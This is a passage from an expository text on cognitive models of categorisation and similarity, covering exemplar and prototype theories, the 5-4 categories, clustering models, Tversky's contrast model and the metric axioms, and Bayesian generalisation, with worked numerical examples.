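In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to dimensions that vary continuously, such as size or brightness. In the result, the generalized context model, similarity decays exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's work on generalisation. For separable dimensions the model is

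$$s(y,x) = e^{-c\sum_k w_k|y_k - x_k|}, \qquad P(A\mid y) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(y,a)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{x \in C} s(y,x)}$$

The weights w<sub>k</sub> add up to 1 and represent how much attention a person pays to each dimension. The sensitivity c controls how fast similarity falls off. When c is large, only near-duplicates of a stored case count. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that the exponential of a city-block distance gives back Medin and Schaffer's rule, because the exponential of a sum is a product:

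$$e^{-c\sum_k w_k|y_k-x_k|} = \prod_k e^{-c\,w_k|y_k-x_k|}$$

If a concept is a set of remembered cases, typicality needs no separate explanation. A robin is a typical bird because it resembles many remembered birds, and a penguin is less typical because it resembles few.

### A case where the two models disagree

Suppose items vary along one dimension. Category A has members at 0 and 10, and category B has members at 4, 5 and 6. Both prototypes, which are the category averages, are at 5. A new item at 1 is therefore 4 away from each prototype, and the prototype model gives A a probability of one half.

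The exemplar model, with c = 1, gives

$$P(A\mid 1) = \frac{e^{-1}+e^{-9}}{e^{-1}+e^{-9}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}+e^{-5}} \approx \frac{0.368}{0.443} \approx 0.83$$

Nearly all of A's support comes from the member at 0. By symmetry, an item at 9 also belongs to A with probability 0.83. For an item at 5, halfway between them, the probability of A is below 0.01. A's region contains 1 and 9 but not 5, so it is not convex. Exemplar theory therefore gives no reason to expect convex concepts unless the stored cases happen to cluster.

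A prototype model can do better if a person stores the variance of each category along with its average. A then becomes a wide bell curve centred on 5 and B a narrow one, and an item at 1 almost certainly falls under A. This model also gives A a non-convex region, since B takes the middle. But it makes 5 the most typical value of A, although no member of A has been near 5. In the exemplar model, an item at 5 has a summed similarity to A of only 0.013, compared with 1.00 for an item at 0. Typicality ratings could therefore distinguish the two models even where their classifications agree.

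### The 5-4 categories

Medin and Schaffer's second experiment used the same idea with geometric figures that varied in form, size, colour and position. Each dimension had two values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A had five training items (1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111), and category B had four (1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000). Psychologists have reused these "5-4" categories many times since.

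The items to watch are 1110 and 1010, which both belong to A. The most common value in A is 1 on every dimension, so A's prototype is 1111. Item 1110 matches it in three places and 1010 in only two of those three, so 1110 should be at least as easy however people weight the dimensions. The exemplar model predicts the opposite. Item 1010 is one step away from two other members of A and from no member of B. Item 1110 is one step away from one other member of A and from two members of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5, the probability of A comes to

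$$P(A\mid 1010) = \frac{2.25}{2.25+0.875} = 0.72, \qquad P(A\mid 1110) = \frac{2.25}{2.25+1.1875} \approx 0.65$$

People were more accurate on 1010. Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric figures or drawings of faces, and the context model fitted all of them better than models that add up evidence from separate features. This is good evidence against a plain average but weaker evidence that people store every case, because other models can also outperform an average. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar task with nine training items, in which people sorted new items as if they had learned a simple rule and memorised its exceptions.

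Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that most such experiments used about four items per category, repeated them many times, and chose categories whose members had little in common. People may then find it easiest to memorise each item's label without forming any idea of the category. Experimenters also tended to fit their models only to performance at the end of training, when people already knew the items well.

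### From prototypes to exceptions during learning

Smith and Minda therefore used larger and better separated categories, and fitted both models at each stage of learning. The items were 14 pronounceable six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". Each position could hold one of two letters, so a word can be written as six 0s and 1s. In the version that best separates the theories, one category contained its prototype (000000), five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception such as 111101, which shares five letters with the other category's prototype, 111111.

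MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, describe Smith and Minda's second experiment, in which 16 people each completed 560 trials. From the beginning, people mostly sorted the prototypes and similar items correctly but put the exceptions in the wrong category. Their accuracy on the exceptions did not improve for the first three tenths of the training. It then began to rise, and by about halfway people were sorting the exceptions correctly on average. In Smith and Minda's fits, the prototype model described the early stages better and the exemplar model described the later ones better. With smaller and less distinct categories, the exemplar model fit better from the start.

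An exemplar model with low sensitivity can also produce the early mistakes, because the exception's resemblance to half a dozen words in the other category outweighs its match with itself. If the two categories mirror each other and each mismatched letter multiplies similarity by 0.5, the model assigns the exception to its own category with a probability of 0.42. With a multiplier of 0.2, the probability rises to 0.71. People could therefore have stored cases all along and gradually learned to tell them apart. Smith and Minda's argument depends on the whole pattern of responses, which the standard exemplar model fitted poorly in the early stages even though its sensitivity was a free parameter.

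They also warned against averaging people's data before fitting a model, because averaging had hidden how well the prototype model fit many individuals in their study. People do seem to differ in which model fits them best. Jagadish and colleagues fitted several models to data from a replication of the nonsense-word task. They estimated that the generalized context model would best explain the choices of 24 per cent of people, a rule-based model 20 per cent and their own neural network 32 per cent.

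### Photographs of natural things

Findings from experiments with nonsense words and coloured shapes may not apply to everyday categories such as dogs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, asked 2,570 people to sort small photographs into ten categories such as bird, cat, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs, about 50 for each. Nearly everyone agreed on most pictures, but people disagreed about some, and the proportion of people choosing each category showed how dog-like or cat-like a picture seemed.

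Both models require coordinates for every picture, which the researchers took from several sources, including the raw pixels and the final layers of two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and DenseNet. The source of the coordinates made far more difference than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's judgements well with coordinates from the two networks and badly with pixels.

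There were three prototype models. One used plain distance from the average. Another learned from the human data how much each dimension should count, and the third learned this separately for each category, which gives every prototype its own spread. The two with learned weights did about as well as the exemplar model, even though they compared a picture with one point per category and the exemplar model compared it with 1,000 stored pictures. In an earlier version of the paper, Battleday and colleagues (2019) concluded that prototypes outperform exemplars, but in the published version they call the two comparable. They also reported in the earlier version that the plain-distance model did worse than the networks' own output probabilities.

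They attribute this to the coordinates having hundreds of dimensions. In simulations with complicated categories and few dimensions, the exemplar model outperformed the prototype model as the number of training cases grew, which matches the usual laboratory findings. With many dimensions, the two models did equally well, because there are so many more ways to place a flat boundary that one of them usually separates the categories well enough.

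Battleday and colleagues acknowledge a serious complication. AlexNet and DenseNet learned to classify these ten categories with flat boundaries, so their training had already arranged the pictures in a way that suits prototypes. The researchers reply that prototypes also did about as well as exemplars on raw pixels, which training had not arranged. But neither model predicted people's judgements well from pixels, so that comparison tells us little. The study shows that a summary of each category can be enough to predict people's judgements of photographs in a suitable space, but it leaves open whether people's own mental space is like that.

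Exemplar models can also predict how people classify natural objects. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe work by Nosofsky and others in which an exemplar model did this for photographs of rocks. The rocks' coordinates in the model came from people's judgements of which rocks look alike, scaled to eight dimensions. Bennett and Gobet object that this leaves much of the problem unsolved, because a theory of categorisation should explain how people judge rocks to be alike.

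### Between one average and every case

A person could also store a few averages per category, such as separate ones for songbirds, birds of prey and penguins. Several models work this way, and they differ mainly in their rules for when to add a new average.

SUSTAIN, a model by Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis, starts simple and adds a cluster only after a surprising event. In Bennett and Gobet's account, this can be a wrong prediction or an item too unlike every existing cluster. Someone who has seen only robins and sparrows would have one cluster for birds, and the first penguin would start another. More complicated categories therefore end up with more clusters. Only the cluster that best matches a new item determines its category, whereas in the generalized context model every stored case contributes.

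John Anderson's rational model, from around 1990, treats the same choice as a problem in probability. After n items, and before the model looks at the features of the next one, the probabilities that the item joins an existing cluster with n<sub>k</sub> members or starts a new cluster are

$$P(\text{join } k) = \frac{\kappa n_k}{(1-\kappa)+\kappa n}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \frac{1-\kappa}{(1-\kappa)+\kappa n}$$

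The coupling parameter κ is the probability that any two items belong together. With κ = 0.5 and nine items so far, the next one starts a new cluster with probability 0.1 and joins a cluster of six with probability 0.6. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well the item's features fit each cluster. If κ is 1, everything goes into one cluster. If κ is 0, every item gets its own cluster, so the model only stores individual cases. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that Medin and Schaffer's model is a special case of Anderson's.

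MacLellan and colleagues' model arranges clusters in a tree, with individual cases at the tips and broader summaries towards the root. It reproduced the shift that Smith and Minda found, including the long delay before any improvement on the exceptions. The delay depended on a setting that controls how readily the model forms large clusters. It appeared at a value of 2, but at values below 0.6 the model sorted the exceptions correctly from the first stage. A single mechanism can therefore behave as though it used averages or remembered cases. But the researchers tried several settings and kept one that produced the effect, so the match is not strong evidence that people have such a tree.

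### Both theories as estimates of density

A statistical reading puts all these models on one scale. To estimate how common birds of each size and colour are, someone could fit a single bell curve to the birds they have seen, or centre a small bump on each bird's size and colour and add the bumps together. Statisticians call either result a density estimate, and in 1995 the psychologists Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese proposed that categorisation is density estimation.

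The exemplar model fits this reading exactly. Let n<sub>A</sub> be the number of stored cases of A, and let p̂(y | A) be the average height at y of the bumps on those cases, scaled so that each bump has an area of 1. The summed similarity is then n<sub>A</sub> p̂(y | A) times a constant. The constant is the same for every category and cancels, which leaves

$$P(A\mid y) = \frac{n_A\,\hat p(y\mid A)}{n_A\,\hat p(y\mid A) + n_B\,\hat p(y\mid B)}$$

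This is Bayes' rule, with the number of stored cases in each category used as the measure of how common that category is. The prototype model with squared Euclidean distance follows the same rule, but it uses one bell curve per category, all of the same width, and treats the categories as equally common. SUSTAIN and the rational model are in between, with a few curves per category.

The dispute is partly about how flexible an estimate people use. A single bell curve needs few cases but cannot fit a category with two clumps, while a sum of bumps can approach almost any shape, given enough cases. Smith and Minda's participants saw all 14 words in every block, so they had met every case by the end of the first one. Their later improvement must have come from better memory of the words or more attention to the right letters. This makes it hard to explain the shift Smith and Minda found as learners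 moving to a more flexible estimate once they had seen enough cases.

### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

In 1990 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that no behavioural experiment can settle the general question of whether people store exemplars or abstractions. Judgements depend on both what is stored and how it is read out, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. For example, someone who stores only individual cases can average them when asked a question, and so answer like someone who stored the average. Hintzman presented his multiple-trace theory of memory as the logical extreme of the exemplar approach, using only individual experiences to explain what others had attributed to stored abstractions.

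A summary can also imitate remembered cases. It may include how often each feature occurs and how often each pair or triple of features occurs together, and with enough such detail the cases can be recovered from it. In the earlier example, a person might remember only that category A has two members, an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The only two points on a line with those statistics are 0 and 10, so the summary loses no information.

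Barsalou's argument still allows experiments to test a specific claim about what people store and how they use it. The 5-4 results, for example, count against the claim that people store only an average and compare new items with it by distance. But experiments cannot rule out every abstraction or every set of exemplars at once. Medin and Schaffer assumed that people's judgements rest on stored cases, and did not deny that people also have general knowledge about categories.

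### The pet fish problem

Concepts also have to combine. People understand "pet fish" without having to learn it separately, and in 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that prototypes cannot explain how. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout. A typical pet fish is a guppy, which resembles neither, and averaging the pet and fish prototypes would not produce anything like it.

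Their target was a rule from fuzzy logic, in which the degree to which something belongs to a combination is the smaller of its degrees for the two parts:

$$m_{\text{pet fish}}(x) = \min\big(m_{\text{pet}}(x),\, m_{\text{fish}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose the score for a combined concept is the lower of the scores for its parts. A guppy that scores, say, 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish would then score only 0.4 as a pet fish. Yet people consider a guppy a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. The rule also fails for contradictions. Something that is an apple to degree 0.5 would also be "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, but the degree should be 0.

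Osherson and Smith suggested that people use a prototype only to recognise things quickly, and that each concept also has a core, which is used when concepts are combined. This solves the problem of how concepts combine if cores exist, but a core looks very much like a definition, and nobody has managed to state one for GAME or KNOWLEDGE.

James Hampton defended prototype theory by revising its account of how concepts combine. In his model, people pool the attributes of both concepts and then remove the ones that conflict. For "pet fish", they drop "cuddly" and "eaten". If they already know the combined class, they add what they remember about it, such as that pet fish live in bowls. Hampton also showed that human combinations often break the rules of logic. People call chess "a sport which is a game" but deny that it is a sport. A theory of human concepts should predict that mistake, but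 a theory in which definitions combine by strict logic would not.

However, the bowl comes from experience with actual pet fish, not from the prototype of either "pet" or "fish". This seems to favour exemplar theories, since a person who remembers some guppies can draw on those memories. But people can also work out that a pet walrus would need a pool and a lot of fish, even though they have no pet walruses to remember. Exemplar theories therefore need an account of how concepts combine as much as prototype theories do, and stored cases provide less to build one from.

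### What a method would have to return

If BIRD is a prototype, a method should return a point in activation space and a spread around it. The point alone would not be enough. In the example with two averages at 5, a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that A and B were the same concept. With Σ<sub>C</sub> for the matrix that records how much the members of C vary in each direction, the distance to compute is

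$$d_C(y) = (y-\mu_C)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_C^{-1}\,(y-\mu_C)$$

which counts a difference for less in directions where members of the category vary a lot. If the model works more like SUSTAIN, the method should return several such points, and a researcher who averaged robins and penguins together would get a point that stands for no bird in particular.

If BIRD is a collection of exemplars, the method should instead list the individual cases behind each decision and the share each contributed. Removing a case would then strongly affect judgements about similar items and barely affect the rest. In the same example, removing the member of A at 0 lowers the probability of A for an item at 1 from 0.83 to less than 0.01, but hardly changes it for an item at 9. If BIRD is a prototype, removing one member out of a thousand moves the average by 1/999 of that member's distance from it, which slightly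 shifts every judgement that depends on the average. To tell the two apart, a researcher can remove a single robin from a network's training data or prompt and see which judgements change.

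## Tversky's case for features against distance

Theories of regions, prototypes and exemplars all place items in a space, with similar items close together. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought this suited colours and tones but not faces, countries or personalities, which people seem to compare feature by feature. He also argued that people's similarity judgements break the three metric axioms, the rules that every distance has to obey. He thought the evidence was stronger against some axioms than others, calling minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling".

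### Mistaken identity and the order of comparison

The evidence against minimality comes from confusions, which psychologists often treat as a measure of similarity, as with the Morse signals. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. If confusion measures similarity, that object is more similar to something else than to itself, but an object can't be closer to something else than to itself under any distance measure. However, people who are unsure may just favour certain answers, so these data are weak evidence about similarity.

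To test symmetry, Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as Belgium and Luxembourg. They asked 69 students which order they preferred for each comparison, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 20. The groups saw the same pairs in opposite orders, so one rated how similar China is to North Korea and the other rated the reverse.

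Similarity ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea about 13.1. Across all pairs the average gap was only 0.42 points, and a few pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, showed the reverse. Other students rated how different the countries were, and their ratings were higher when the more prominent country came first, as Tversky's account predicts.

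An experiment with letters makes it harder to attribute the asymmetry to a preference for certain answers. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, one after the other, and asked 32 people only whether the two were the same. One letter stayed fixed for a block of trials while the other varied. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the varying letter was part of the fixed one, as F is part of E, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the varying letter contained the fixed one.

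### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example based on one by William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia in 1977 because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia therefore seem to add up to less than the distance from Jamaica to Russia, which the triangle inequality rules out.

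Ratings of these countries could not settle the matter. Suppose people rate the three dissimilarities at 2, 3 and 9. Then 2 + 3 is less than 9, and the inequality fails. But nobody knows where zero lies on a rating scale, so a researcher may add the same constant k to every rating. The left side of the inequality gains 2k and the right side only k:

$$(\delta(a,b)+k)+(\delta(b,c)+k)-(\delta(a,c)+k) = \big[\delta(a,b)+\delta(b,c)-\delta(a,c)\big]+k$$

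With k = 4 the ratings become 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy the inequality. Any set of ratings will satisfy it if the constant is large enough.

In 1982, Tversky and Gati, in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, got round this by testing the inequality together with a second assumption, segmental additivity. This is the assumption that if m lies on the straight line between a and c, the distances from a to m and from m to c add up to the distance from a to c. Take figures that vary in two separable attributes, with a at (0, 0), c at (2, 2), m at (1, 1) and a corner point b at (2, 0). The triangle inequality makes the route through b at least as long as the direct distance, which by additivity equals the route through m:

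$$\delta(a,b)+\delta(b,c) \;\ge\; \delta(a,m)+\delta(m,c)$$

Each side now has two dissimilarities, so any added constant cancels. If people judge both steps through m to be larger than both steps through b, at least one of the two assumptions is false.

Tversky and Gati expected this result because they predicted that an exact match would count for extra, and b matches a exactly on one attribute, whereas m differs from a slightly on both. Their studies of house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms supported the prediction. This is a problem for city-block and Euclidean distance, which both have additive segments, but the triangle inequality can still hold. If dissimilarity is the sum of the square roots of the differences on each attribute, each step through m is 1 + 1 = 2, each step through b is about 1.41, and the direct distance is about 2.83. The steps through m are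 larger, but neither route is shorter than the direct distance. Anyone who accepts that each further increase in a difference adds less to dissimilarity, as seems to be true for colour, can therefore give up additivity and keep the triangle inequality.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, point out that Tversky had only an anecdote about Jamaica, and they collected the ratings. To turn distances into similarities, they used Shepard's exponential rule, s = e<sup>−d</sup>, under which the triangle inequality becomes

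$$s(a,c) \;\ge\; s(a,b)\,s(b,c)$$

The researchers recruited 431 people online, who rated either 19 triples of countries or 21 triples of other things, one pair at a time, from 1 to 9. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. Among the 191 people they kept for the countries, 41.4 per cent violated the inequality for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Among the 197 they kept for the other triples, 59.4 per cent violated it for razor, knife and fork. Random ratings would violate it 25 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked all the triples in the hope of finding violations, but the rate was significantly above chance for only 4 of the 19 country triples and 10 of the 21 others.

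Adding a constant k to every distance still multiplies every similarity by e<sup>−k</sup>, though, so the result depends on treating a rating of 9 as distance zero. Someone who rates the pairs 7, 7 and 3 has similarities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.75 × 0.75 is well above 0.25. If a rating of 9 meant a similarity of 0.4, the values would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the violation would disappear because 0.3 × 0.3 is less than 0.1. The study is good evidence against one way of combining distance with Shepard's rule, but weaker evidence against distance in general.

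### How many things can share a nearest neighbour

Another test uses only the rank order of the similarities. In a flat plane, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. Suppose p is the nearest neighbour of both a and b. Then a and b are at least as far from each other as either is from p, so ab is the longest side of the triangle and the angle at p is at least 60 degrees. At most six such angles fit round a point. In three dimensions the limit is twelve neighbours.

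In 1986, Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson applied this idea to 100 sets of similarity data. Most of the perceptual data sets, such as judgements of colours and sounds, fell within the limits a spatial model implies, but many of the data sets about meanings did not. The most extreme sets included a category's name along with its members. When people judged various fruits together with the word "fruit", nearly every fruit had "fruit" as its nearest neighbour.

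Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, work out how much of this crowding to expect by chance. For each item i, they count the other items that have i as their nearest neighbour, and call this count N<sub>i</sub>. The average of N<sub>i</sub> is always 1, because every item has one nearest neighbour, so they use the average of N<sub>i</sub>² to measure how far the data centre on a few items. For a large number of points scattered evenly at random, this measure is 1.5 on a line and rises towards 2 as dimensions are added. If "fruit" were the nearest neighbour of all 20 fruits on a list, the measure would be (20² + 1²)/21, or about 19.

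A defender of Gärdenfors could answer that FRUIT is a region and an apple is a point inside it, so his theory doesn't represent both as points. The geometric limit also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so it rules out almost nothing in a space with hundreds of them.

### The contrast model

In Tversky's own theory, an object a is a set of features A. The similarity of a to b depends on the features they share, A ∩ B, on those that only a has, A − B, and on those that only b has, B − A. From a few assumptions about the order of people's judgements, he proved that similarity can take the form

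$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

One of these assumptions is that adding a shared feature, or removing an unshared one, always makes two things more similar. This is why the letter E is more like F than like I. In the contrast model, the function f measures the salience of a set of features, which depends on factors such as how intense, frequent or familiar they are. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and depend on the task.

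Suppose that North Korea and China share 3 features, that North Korea has 1 of its own and China 5, and that all are equally salient. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2,

$$S(\text{North Korea},\text{China}) = 3 - 0.5(1) - 0.2(5) = 1.5$$

$$S(\text{China},\text{North Korea}) = 3 - 0.5(5) - 0.2(1) = 0.3$$

The order matters because α is larger than β. Tversky assumed that people concentrate on the subject of a comparison, the thing they are asked about, and so give more weight to its unshared features. In general, the difference between the two orders is

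$$S(a,b)-S(b,a) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\big[f(B-A)-f(A-B)\big]$$

so the asymmetry disappears if the objects are equally salient, or if the question is simply how similar they are to each other, which gives people no reason to concentrate on either. The model also allows minimality to fail. An object's similarity to itself is θf(A), which is higher for objects with more features.

The ratio model uses the same ingredients but keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

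$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)}$$

With the same numbers, North Korea's similarity to China is 3/4.5, or 0.67, and China's to North Korea is 3/5.7, or 0.53.

To find the features of real objects, Tversky had 40 people list the characteristics of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. The lists contained 324 features. Simple counts of shared and unshared features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. When he took account of how many people had mentioned each feature, the correlation rose to 0.87, although he had not used the similarity ratings to choose any weights. Shared features alone gave a correlation of 0.84, so the unshared ones added little.

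The contrast model also explains a result that is hard to explain with any single distance. Some students chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and others chose which was more different. Of those asked about similarity, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Of those asked about difference, 70 per cent also chose the two Germanys. If difference were the opposite of similarity, these percentages should add up to 100, not 137. Tversky's explanation is that people know a lot about both Germanys, so they can think of many shared and unshared features, and they give more weight to the shared ones when asked about similarity. Across 20 such choices the effect was smaller, with an average sum of 113.5.

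Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, tested another difference between the theories on 244 students. If two drawn faces are given the same hat, a distance model predicts that the distance between them stays the same, because they differ by zero on the new dimension, while the contrast model predicts that they look more alike, because they now share another feature. Adding a dimension with a fixed value increased similarity, as the contrast model predicts.

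### How the other options change which features count

The salience of a feature can depend on what else people are comparing. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. He proposed that people sort the countries into groups and give more weight to the features that define the groups. On this account, people group Poland with Hungary and so match Austria with Sweden, but when Norway replaces Poland, they group Norway with Sweden and match Austria with Hungary.

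Vote-splitting could explain part of this change, since some students who would otherwise have picked Sweden would pick Norway. But it doesn't quite explain all of it. In the first set, at most 51 per cent of students, those who chose Hungary or Poland, could have considered Hungary more similar to Austria than Sweden was. In the second set, at least 60 per cent did. With only 35 students in each group, the remaining gap could be chance. Across all 20 such comparisons, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

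A second experiment avoided the problem by asking students to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. The pairs appeared either in a list from one continent or in a list that mixed European and American pairs. "European" helps to distinguish countries only in the mixed lists, so it should gain weight there and raise the similarity of the European pairs. Average similarity was 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists. It rose for 11 of the 16 pairs but fell by two points for Sweden and Norway.

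### What defenders of geometry can say

Tversky and Gati conceded that the effects they found were small. They wrote that a Euclidean map may still summarise similarity data well, much as surveyors can use plane geometry over short distances on a round earth. Other psychologists tried to explain the effects with spatial models.

In 1978, Carol Krumhansl proposed that similarity depends on how crowded the space is as well as on distance. If ρ(a) is the density of points around a, her corrected dissimilarity is

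$$D(a,b) = d(a,b) + u\,\rho(a) + v\,\rho(b)$$

where u and v are weights. The two orders differ when u and v differ and one item has more close neighbours than the other. Minimality can fail too, because D(a,a) is larger in a crowded area. The triangle inequality cannot fail, at least with positive weights, since the detour through b always gains an extra (u + v)ρ(b):

$$D(a,b)+D(b,c)-D(a,c) = \big[d(a,b)+d(b,c)-d(a,c)\big] + (u+v)\,\rho(b)$$

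To explain the case of Jamaica and Russia, Krumhansl therefore had to add the idea that people sometimes compare things only on the dimensions those things share. Yearsley and colleagues object that the theory does not specify when people do this or which dimensions they choose.

The generalized context model can express the same idea naturally, because its attention weights can change from one comparison to the next. For example, Jamaica could be at 0 on both geography and politics, Cuba at 0 on geography and 1 on politics, and Russia at 1 on both. The distance is 0 if people attend only to geography when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, and again 0 if they attend only to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. With equal weights of 0.5, the distance from Jamaica to Russia is 1. Each judgement uses a proper distance, but the weights differ across the three. Yearsley and colleagues consider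 this an explanation after the fact unless something independent predicts the weights, and they make the same complaint about the contrast model.

Robert Nosofsky's answer to the asymmetry, published in 1991, was to separate similarity from bias. Suppose a judgement is the sum of a symmetric similarity s and one number for each item in each position:

$$J(a,b) = s(a,b) + r(a) + c(b)$$

The judgement can then be asymmetric while the similarity is not. If China is better known, it may attract higher ratings as the second item of a comparison, whatever the first item is. The contrast model turns out to have exactly this form when the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its features. In that case f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the model becomes

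$$S(a,b) = (\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A) - \beta f(B)$$

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one item. For North Korea and China this gives 1.7 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.5, as before. So asymmetric ratings cannot show that people compare features, because a spatial model with a bias for each item can produce the same asymmetries.

Symmetric versions of the contrast model are even closer to geometry. Tversky reports a proof by Shmuel Sattath that, if salience is additive and α = β, the features can always be reweighted so that similarity equals a constant minus the total weight of the unshared features. That total satisfies all three metric axioms. The contrast model differs from a distance model mainly because its weights can change with the order of comparison, the question asked and the set of things compared.

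### A Bayesian account of both

In *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) offered one theory to cover both spaces and features. They began with Shepard's problem of generalisation, which is to judge how likely something true of x is to be true of y. In one of their examples, a doctor knows that a patient with a hormone level of 60 is healthy and wonders which other levels are healthy too.

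The doctor considers hypotheses about the full set of healthy levels. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h). If x is a random healthy case, the probability of seeing it under h is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of levels in the set, so smaller sets that contain x gain more support. The probability that y is healthy too is the share of the total support that goes to hypotheses containing both:

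$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{\sum_{h \ni x,y} P(h)/|h|}{\sum_{h \ni x} P(h)/|h|}$$

Suppose there are only three hypotheses, initially equally likely: 55 to 65, 50 to 70, and 30 to 90. They contain 11, 21 and 61 whole numbers. After the healthy patient at 60, the probability that 62 is healthy is 1, since all three ranges include it. The probability is 0.41 for 68 and 0.11 for 80. With many overlapping intervals, the steps become a smooth curve that falls with distance, which is how the theory recovers Shepard's spaces. The theory also handles several examples. If the doctor then meets healthy patients at 58 and 63, the support for each hypothesis becomes P(h)/|h|³, and the probability for 68 drops to 0.13.

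Hypotheses don't have to be intervals, however. A feature such as "communist" also picks out a set of things, so "whatever I have just learned is true of communist countries" is a hypothesis of the same kind. Let X be the hypotheses that contain x, Y those that contain y, and f their total support. The formula then becomes

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{f(X\cap Y)}{f(X\cap Y)+f(X-Y)}$$

This is Tversky's ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0. If every feature in the earlier example has equal support, a fact about North Korea extends to China with probability 3/4, and a fact about China extends to North Korea with probability 3/8. That matches the direction of Tversky's asymmetry if people interpret "how similar is North Korea to China?" as a question about whether facts about North Korea extend to China. The predicted asymmetry reverses if they interpret it as a question about whether facts about China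 extend to North Korea.

On this account, whether people use a space or a list of features depends on which hypotheses they consider, and both can apply to the same objects. But the theory takes the hypotheses as given. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, objected that this gets the order backwards, because people often find hypotheses by comparing things. Someone who compares an atom with the solar system may only then notice that both have small bodies around a large one.

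### Whether the asymmetry is stored

In Tversky's model, most of the asymmetry arises in the readout, when people weight the features they have stored. North Korea has the same features whichever country comes first, but people give them different weights. The only stored source of asymmetry is the difference in salience between the countries, which has no effect on symmetry if α = β. The contrast model therefore predicts that the same person, with the same knowledge, will give asymmetric answers to a directional question and symmetric answers to a neutral one.

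A small manipulation can make similarity ratings more asymmetric. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, people rated pairs of colour patches, which have few features to list, before and after an unrelated task that showed some colours ten times as often as others. Their ratings were more asymmetric afterwards. This fits Nosofsky's account, in which each item has its own bias, but it also fits Tversky's, in which frequency makes items more salient. Under either account, the change would be a poor reason to conclude that people had stopped representing the colours as points in a space.

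Even violations of the triangle inequality can come from how people use a space. Yearsley and colleagues favour a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory. In the simplest case, concepts are directions, and the similarity of two concepts is the squared cosine of the angle between them. If Jamaica and Russia are at right angles and Cuba is halfway between, Cuba's similarity to each is 0.5, but Jamaica's to Russia is 0. Their inequality would require at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The representation is still geometric, but its similarities do not behave like those computed from distances by Shepard's rule.

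Tversky's evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that people judge similarity from one fixed distance. It is much weaker evidence on whether they store points or features.

### Features, their salience and a rule for comparing them

The contrast model is a theory of similarity, so Tversky needed a further step to explain concepts. He scored a potential category by adding up the similarities of all pairs of its members and multiplying the sum by a factor that depends on the number of members. The smallest categories score highest if the factor turns the sum into an average, because sedans are more alike than cars in general, while the largest score highest if it leaves the sum unchanged, because every new member adds similarity. People prefer "car" to both "sedan" and "vehicle" as the everyday category, so the factor has to be somewhere in between. Tversky did not derive its value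 independently, so the theory can fit this preference but not predict it.

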